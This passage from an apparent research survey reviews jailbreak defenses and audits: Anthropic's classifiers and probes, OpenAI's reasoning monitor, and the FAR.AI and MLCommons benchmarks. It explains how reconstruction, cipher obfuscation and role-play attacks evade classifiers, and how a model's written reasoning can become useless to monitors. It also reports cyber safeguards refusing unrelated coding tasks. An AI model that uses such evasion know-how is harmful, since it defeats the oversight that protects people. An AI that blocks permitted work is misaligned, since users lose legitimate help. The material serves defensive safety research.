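Participants in the challenge found a universal jailbreak in fewer hours than bounty participants had spent without finding one. One likely reason is that they could immediately check each answer with an automatic grader. Anthropic points out that real attackers could test an answer only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. The deployable version's looser thresholds may also have helped participants,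 if Anthropic used that version.

### Two weaknesses of separate checks

In May 2025 Anthropic moved its bug bounty to the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Further testing of the older design revealed two general weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction and output obfuscation.

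In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the parts of a request through a longer, harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble them. No single part contains anything the input classifier would flag. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, sometimes in a way that makes sense only to someone who has read the request. Suppose a user asks the model to refer to a surprise party as "the dentist". From the reply "The dentist is at seven on Friday", the user learns when the party is, but a classifier that reads only the reply would find nothing in it to flag. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about answers-only filters describes the same problem.

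These attacks make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. These relative drops in accuracy, called jailbreak taxes, are 56% and 34%. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise with a lower tax. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lost little of its performance when jailbroken, which suggests that this concern was justified.

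### Reading the request and answer together

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the conversation every few tokens as the model writes its answer. In the party example, it would check the reply together with the instruction about the dentist. It should also catch many reconstruction attacks, because the model often reassembles the parts in its answer, and the result tends to look like the ciphers the classifier already blocks. The existing input classifier could do this without extra training.

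Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by about half, but with so few cases the evidence is weak. If the two systems were equally strong, a difference this large in the exchange classifier's favor would still occur by chance about one time in four.

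The exchange classifier also took longer to break than the older design. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own account. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

### A cheap first stage

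Anthropic then reduced the cost with a cascade, a two-stage arrangement like OpenAI's two-tier scan. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of traffic reaches the second, the total is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Anthropic's second classifier was about three times the size of its first and received about 10% of traffic. If the first classifier uses one unit of compute per request, the two stages together use an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the larger classifier on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second classifier alone used three times less compute than the original.

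The cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, or about one request in 2,800. In 569,000 red-team queries, bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities, but no attack answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

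A cascade saves money but gives somewhat less protection, because an attack has to get past only one of its two stages. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that attackers might therefore concentrate on the weaker first stage. Anthropic guards against this by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own collection. It cannot check the threshold this way for forms of request missing from that collection.

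### Probes that read the model's activations

The final system, published in January 2026, replaces the small first classifier with a linear probe. The probe reads activations that the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

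The probe joins the activations from every layer at token t into one long vector ψ_t and computes

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b).

W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The number inside the brackets, the logit z_t, is positive when the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

Single tokens can produce misleading spikes, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the logit over the last M = 16 tokens:

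z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16.

Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. The logit of 8 on its own would give a probability of harm of 99.97%, but the average of all sixteen is −1.375, which gives 20%. Sixteen tokens with a logit of 2 would give 88%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

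Training a probe involves the same difficulty as training the output classifier. Two answers may share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, since half of the labels for it say "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by how harmful the probe considers it:

loss = Σ w_t × error_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄_s ÷ τ).

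The second sum covers all the positions s in the exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor the highest scores. If a harmful answer has averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the probe is barely penalized for rating the opening harmless. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any point where the probe is confidently wrong, which suits a system where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

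Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used to train classifiers. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, close to the rate for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Combining the two did better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the final system, the probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on both logits:

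z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield is a counterexample, since it altered the activations enough to succeed on 53% of requests. But their program needed access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted model don't have. Anthropic's argument may therefore hold for Claude unless someone steals the model.

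A probe on the main model also has an advantage against unfamiliar forms because it uses the model's internal representation of the text. If the model can decode a cipher, the decoded meaning is probably somewhere in its activations. But earlier experiments suggest that a probe won't automatically detect that the meaning is harmful. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers, and the direction in the activations that signaled harm was different for the rarest languages than for English.

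### Comparing four generations

The table gives Anthropic's results for each design, with the cost of the older design set at 100.

| System | Cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
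| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the third system the production version, but the longer paper uses that term for the fourth. The fourth system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, but it refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade.

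Anthropic reports that its refusal rate fell 87% from that of the original classifiers, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, which comes from a rebuilt version of the older design. These rates count every refused request, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

Red-teamers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three newer designs combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the older one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in favor of the newer designs only about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the classifiers, because Anthropic also changed the prizes, half of the questions and the guarded model between campaigns.

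### What a long search without success can establish

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate, then finding none in that time rules out, at 95% confidence, an average of less than about 580 hours per jailbreak (1,736 ÷ 3). The result is still consistent with an average of 600 hours, which is 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, or less than a week for a team of twenty.

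Even this bound assumes that future attackers resemble the testers. The testers worked for prizes of up to $35,000, and someone with a stronger motive might persist longer. Automated tools also let attackers do more in an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search, which beat Anthropic's deployed classifiers, used about 660,000 queries, more than all the participants in the cascade's bounty sent combined.

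A long search by red-teamers is much better evidence of robustness than a high score on old attacks, because red-teamers can adapt to what they learn and try forms of request that the developer never considered. If the search fails, it shows that a particular group, given its access, rewards and effort, did not break the system. It cannot show that the system has no flaws, and the result applies only to the version they attacked.

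Repairs are easier to measure. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a new classifier blocked one recently discovered technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about.

### The arithmetic of layers

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of those requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

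Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from one shared blind spot, such as a cipher none of them can decode. Requests in that cipher make up 5% of all requests, and every one gets through. Each layer misses about 5.3% (5 ÷ 95) of the rest, so very few of those get past all three. The combined miss rate is about 5.01%, fifty times higher than before. Adding more layers with the same blind spot would never bring it below 5%, but a fourth layer that could decode the cipher would cut it to about 1.5%, even if that layer missed 30% of all requests.

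The 5% is an average over a fixed mix of requests. An attacker who discovers the cipher can use it for every request, and all of them will get through. The existence of a shared blind spot therefore matters more to a determined attacker than its size, which mainly affects how long the blind spot takes to find.

Sharma and colleagues tested their layers on a sample of prompts from the first bounty. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate was low even without safety training because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier. Measuring how much the two classifiers overlap would also require knowing what share of attacks the output classifier stops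 on its own.

Developers can try to make layers work differently so that the same attack is less likely to defeat them all. OpenAI trains its refusals and classifiers separately, and Anthropic combines a probe with a classifier that reads text. But Cunningham and colleagues trained both the probe and the classifier on the same kind of data, so a form of request missing from that data could still defeat both.

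### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI's o1 decoded a ROT13 request in its written reasoning, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have seen the request in plain English. In principle, such a monitor can read requests in any cipher that the model decodes in writing, without a decoder of its own.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor for outside users that reads the model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation. The monitor runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also expects false alarms and told users that the checks might interrupt legitimate tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

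This monitor looks for misalignment, where the model does something its user did not ask for, such as transferring data without permission. A jailbreak is different because the user wants the harmful result. OpenAI says its separate misuse monitor scans the messages in a conversation. OpenAI's published results for Astra therefore don't show how much a reasoning monitor would help against encoded requests.

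The reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 16.1% of cases and Astra in 60.9%. In one test, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about something else. Astra answered correctly, but its written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, so a monitor reading it would have learned nothing about the question.

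OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in Astra's reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Harmful projects that take many steps should therefore remain visible in the reasoning for now. But a strong model may be able to decode a simple cipher without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then lose its main advantage over one that reads only the conversation.

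### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI used its own automated attackers to search for jailbreaks of Astra. The attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computation needed to run the attackers. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Previously known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit.

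Four private companies also attacked the system and were told which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to obtain forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the work. These criteria sensibly exclude useless answers, but the companies may have found weaker jailbreaks that did not count.

Astra also did better than earlier models against automated attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from those used in training. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the outer safeguards. This is the closest published test of whether Astra's refusals extend to new attacks, although OpenAI chose which attackers counted as different.

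### The cost to ordinary users

The low refusal rates in Anthropic's research come from classifiers for a narrow set of weapons topics. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also has safeguards for cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests look much more alike. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered when they did. A session can contain many requests, so this rate can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05%.

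Anthropic sells the model underlying Fable to approved organizations under the name Mythos, with fewer restrictions, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that it still does. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A refusal rate would miss this loss in performance because the user gets a worse answer rather than a refusal.

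### Tests by government institutes

Government testers can attack a system with more access than the public has, and they have no stake in its sales. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, their findings included ciphers that evaded the classifiers, universal jailbreaks and automated methods for improving attacks. Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response. The same kinds of weakness led to the exchange classifier.

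The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described how the UK institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, close to the seven hours Davies had reported for some earlier models. These are a practiced team's times, so they are not comparable with the total hours of a public bounty.

According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also supported extended work on finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without lowering the model's scores on public hacking tests. This weakens the hope, based on one early trial with Claude, that jailbreaks would make a model worse at long projects.

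More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In the institute's data, Davies found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and attributed the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not lead models to refuse harmful requests in new forms.

Outside tests depend on the developer's cooperation. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. Safeguards change with each release, so the institute's earlier findings are only a rough guide to a version it has not attacked.

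## Standardized audits of released models

A standardized audit runs the same attacks on every model and scores all the answers the same way. Bounties and institute tests each examine one company's system under their own rules, so their results don't reliably show which company's model is hardest to jailbreak. In 2026, FAR.AI published a large audit of commercial models, and MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, published a large audit of downloadable models.

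### How FAR.AI built its attacks

FAR.AI's 67 techniques fall into four groups. Twenty-three core strategies carry the harmful request, for example as a gap in a document that the model is asked to fill. Twenty-one augmentations, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, strengthen an attack without containing the request. Seventeen transformations convert the text into another form, such as Base64 or an image. The other six are fixed follow-up messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

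Timm and colleagues took most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, but rewrote them because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. Each variant combined one core strategy with any number of augmentations and at most one transformation, since models often cannot read text that has been transformed several times. The audit therefore leaves out layered ciphers, which had worked much better than single ones on GPT-4o.

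The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals were technical requests that would be dangerous however they were phrased, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

Running every variant on every goal would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so Timm and colleagues used a funnel. They judged each variant separately for each model and domain.

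| Stage | Goals per domain | Success needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75%, which counts as universal |

A variant that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the funnel should discard few real universal jailbreaks. A variant that works on only 30% would pass about 19% of the time, but the later stages would almost certainly remove it.

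### Two strong models and two weak ones

Timm and colleagues tested the models in July 2026 through the companies' own programming interfaces, with all the outer safeguards in place.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

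On Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored their variants to any model. The expert variants did best in the same domains as the random ones (a correlation of 0.93), so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

Newer models were not always safer. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's variants had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked in Grok 4.5. Grok could recognize harm. When Timm and colleagues asked it only to classify the 360 goals, it labelled 359 as harmful or blocked them.

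If an audit tests 1,000 variants chosen at random and finds no universal jailbreaks, then, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of all variants are universal jailbreaks. In a space of 10⁸ variants, there could still be about 300,000 of them.

Claude Fable 5's outer filters blocked all 360 goals in plain form before the model could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most of the biology and cyber goals but at most 20% of the others, so the model's own refusals probably provided most of the protection in the other domains. The audit contained no harmless requests, so it could not measure over-refusal. This matters for Fable 5 because its filters were blocking almost all biology questions at the time.

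### Jailbreaks that the judge missed

An automatic judge gave each answer three scores: how far it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

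They conclude that the audit may have undercounted jailbreaks without changing the ranking. The undercount could be large. If the judge's misses were spread evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of goals to reach the 75% score needed to count as universal. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a variant that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fall below that threshold.

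Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models, but for Grok and Gemini that is weak evidence of safety. Their biology defenses are probably still better than their other defenses, since their filters blocked 81% to 100% of the plain biology goals. Davies also reported that biological misuse took testers 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The judge's errors are less likely to explain why the search found no universal biology jailbreak in the Anthropic and OpenAI models, because people checked 200 random attempts on two earlier models from those companies and found no successful attack.

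### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculates its headline prices by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price for Grok in the cyber domain alone was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, however, and ten versions of the same trick are really one weakness. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate:

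cost = price per query × queries per variant × variants tried × redundancy.

The imagined attacker screens each variant on 8 requests and tests it on the full 103 only if it succeeds on at least 4. If a share s of variants passes the screen, the average number of queries per variant is 8 + s × (103 − 8). The redundancy factor is 1 when the successful variants are all different and rises as they become more alike.

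Suppose a query costs two cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, one in 50 is universal, and the redundancy factor is 2. Each variant takes an average of 17.5 queries, so the cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $35. Without the screen, it would be $206.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
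| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The two methods rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. For Grok, cyber is the cheapest domain by the first method and, excluding biology, the most expensive by the second.

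When the search found no universal jailbreaks, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues calculated the cost as if the pool had contained three, roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence when none are found. This gives a lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend.

This bound is much rougher than the other figures. It is the same for all twelve empty cells, though the companies charge different prices, and it barely changes with the screening sample, although under the formula it should. It therefore looks more like a common cap than an estimate for each model, and readers cannot use it to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

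The bound also applies only to an attacker who tries FAR.AI's variants in random order. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated search to beat classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed, and spent only a few hundred dollars on queries.

### Newer models in other audits

All four models in FAR.AI's July results now have successors or newer rivals. The security company F5 Labs keeps a separate index, and its August results matched FAR.AI's at the top and bottom. In F5 Labs' *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01 and Grok 4.5 came last with 45.20. F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High third with 93.31. FAR.AI's result for Grok may therefore be out of date, although the two organizations use different tests.

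Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released in November 2026. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt is far short of a universal jailbreak. They also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

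Gray Swan also runs contests in which people can adapt their attacks. In a contest that ended on November 27, participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke at least one model. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of similar harmless ones answered, giving more weight to refusals. The company tests commercial models through their makers' own services. It tests downloadable models without any outer filters, since an attacker could leave those off. It has postponed testing more sophisticated attacks until later versions of the index.

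### The MLCommons benchmark

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They chose the models by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, from violent crime to breaches of privacy.

Each model received every request in plain form and in versions altered by known jailbreaks. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

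gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack.

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Nearly all of it came from the three small models, those with up to 31 billion parameters. Their gap averaged about 21 points, so the five larger models must have averaged close to zero. With only eight models, this comparison is sensitive to where the line between small and large falls. Gemma 4 31B, which is right at the boundary, counts as large and had a negative gap. Moving it to the small group would cut that group's average to below 16 points.

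The benchmark includes twelve attacks, but Maple and colleagues left one out of the results because the automatic judge could not score it properly. The table shows results for the other eleven by category.

| Type of attack | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 11.1% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and two kinds of small change to the text | 12.0–14.9% |

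Models that reliably refuse a kind of request in plain form may not refuse it under attack. Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass destruction. The rates under attack for all eleven kinds of harm were between 14.8% and 22.7%. The rates for plain requests are imprecise because each comes from 192 answers, and the violent crime figure represents only three unsafe answers.

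### Why encodings scored low

Encodings raised the rate of unsafe answers by no more than four points. This may be because developers have known about Base64 and similar tricks since 2023 and have trained models to refuse them. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, describing current defenses as strongest where they check the literal input and weaker against attacks that disguise the user's intent or act on the output.

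Maple and colleagues suggest another explanation, the capability threshold. Some models may have replied harmlessly because they failed to decode the request. This is plausible for the smallest models in the test, and it would make the average misleading. If four of the eight models could not read the encodings and never answered unsafely, an overall unsafe response rate of 13% would mean an average of 26% for the other four.

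The choice of attack settings may also have kept the figure low. Maple and colleagues picked the settings that worked best on three development models, two of them small and more than a year old. A cipher simple enough for those models to read may be so easy for the larger models that they also recognize the request as harmful.

The figure could also be low because the judge misclassified encoded harmful answers as nonsense. Sending harmless requests in the same encodings would help separate these explanations, as it did in earlier cipher experiments.

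### Models that seemed safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps: they gave unsafe answers less often to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Some of this could be chance. Each model's unsafe rate on plain requests comes from 264 answers, so a gap of three or four percentage points in either direction would not be surprising.

The way Maple and colleagues chose the requests also made negative gaps possible. They kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in plain form, so there were unsafe answers that an attack could remove by confusing a model.

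Another possibility is that the models detect the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. This does protect against jailbreaks, but the models would also refuse harmless role play or harmless text in Base64. MLCommons may test for this in future by separating refusals triggered by the jailbreak from those triggered by the request.

A model with a negative gap can still be easy to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful goals in their audit. They may have jailbroken it with methods that work only on downloadable models, but anyone who downloads the model can use those methods too.

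### Scoring a disguised answer

Suppose a model replies "Gur yvoenel bcraf ng avar". A judge that does not recognize ROT13 may dismiss this as gibberish and mark it safe, or find it suspicious and mark it unsafe. Only a judge that decodes it to "The library opens at nine" can score what it means. If the model made encoding mistakes, the judge must also decide how much a real user could recover. A strong language model acting as the judge might fill in details that the answer never contained.

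MLCommons' judge is a group of language models that work in steps. They check for a refusal, look for encodings or unusual formats, decode the text if necessary, and then score the answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it still counts as unsafe.

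Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 859 answers. Its errors ran in the opposite direction to those of FAR.AI's judge.

| Error | FAR.AI | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers marked safe | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers marked unsafe | 2.3% | 37.9% |

MLCommons tuned its judge to miss few unsafe answers, which produced more false alarms. FAR.AI's judge raises few false alarms because an answer has to pass three tests to count as a success.

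The 37.9% false-positive rate cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If it did, the judge would have marked at least that share of answers unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It marked 18.65% unsafe under attack and 11.08% without an attack. The 859 labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, perhaps because the full benchmark contained more plain refusals. The measured error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the results, and a modest difference, such as the one between encodings and no attack, could result entirely from the judge's errors.

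The human labels also have limits. Nine people agreed well on whether each of 40 answers was unsafe (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). One person labelled each of the remaining answers. The set has no examples of two attacks that MLCommons added later.

MLCommons grades each model by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by a reference model's rate, partly to cancel errors that affect all models equally, but division does not cancel false alarms. If a model's true rate is 15% and the reference model's is 5%, the ratio is 3 and the grade is "poor". If the judge's false alarms add ten percentage points to both rates, the ratio becomes 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.7, and the grade improves to "fair".

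### One attack with many settings

Most jailbreaks have settings that an attacker can change, such as the number of worked examples in a prompt. Papers usually report the best setting or a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed two further measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

(best success rate − mean success rate) ÷ best success rate.

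It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that the model answers under at least one setting.

Suppose someone tries three settings of an attack on the same ten requests.

| Setting | Requests answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 10% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 80% |

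The best rate is 60% and the mean is 33.3%, so the sensitivity is (60 − 33.3) ÷ 60, or about 0.44. Union Coverage is 80%. If a developer blocked only setting A, the model would still be exposed on requests 5 to 8.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested small open models with 100 harmful requests. For PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another, they tried three templates, each for up to three rounds. On Mistral 7B, the best single setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean across settings was 40%, but 88% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

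They also tried 36 settings of the random-cipher attack that Huang and colleagues had introduced.

| Model | Best setting | Mean | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The most successful setting on each model left all 26 letters unchanged, so it used no cipher. When some letters were replaced, the highest rates were 28% on Mistral, 4% on Qwen and 8% on Llama. These models are probably too weak to follow most ciphers, and the high figures mainly measure how they respond to the surrounding prompt. However, of the 43 requests that Llama answered, it answered 12 only when some letters were replaced.

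Union Coverage also rises with the number of attempts, whatever the settings. If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, an attacker who repeats a single setting that works 16% of the time could almost always succeed at least once in 36 tries. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran each setting once, so their results do not separate the effect of changing the settings from the effect of trying again. Both help an attacker, but a developer can learn what else to train against only from a weakness tied to particular settings.

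The MLCommons figure for encodings has the same problem because it comes from a small number of attacks at fixed settings. FAR.AI's two pools come closer to showing a whole distribution. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random variants were universal, compared with 46% of the variants an expert picked. Either figure alone would give a poor idea of the model's exposure.

### Fixed tests as a minimum standard

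FAR.AI turned its list of attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably gets usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Other developers already use the defenses needed to meet it, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so a model that fails lacks protection that its developer could have added. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

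Passing an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 variants but not the UK AI Security Institute's testers, who had more access and could revise their attacks after each failure. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave said the audit was deliberately not the hardest possible test, because it left out attacks of that kind.

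Over time, a fixed list also becomes easier to pass. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report so they could fix the weaknesses, and it advises them to add discovered jailbreaks to their own tests. If it repeated the audit with the same 67 techniques, a better score could mean a company had trained against those techniques without improving its defenses against others. MLCommons keeps its exact attacks secret for this reason, and Gray Swan also keeps its test items secret. Auditors could go further and reserve a few whole families of attack for each new round.

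## Reports from real use, including attacker logs and the Fable 5 suspension

Bounties, audits and institute tests show what people can do when asked to break a safeguard. People who misuse models for their own ends only need a method that works. The evidence about them comes mostly from chat logs that attackers left exposed and from developers' reports on misuse they detected. One jailbreak, which led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, also has an unusually full public record.

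### Logs that attackers left behind

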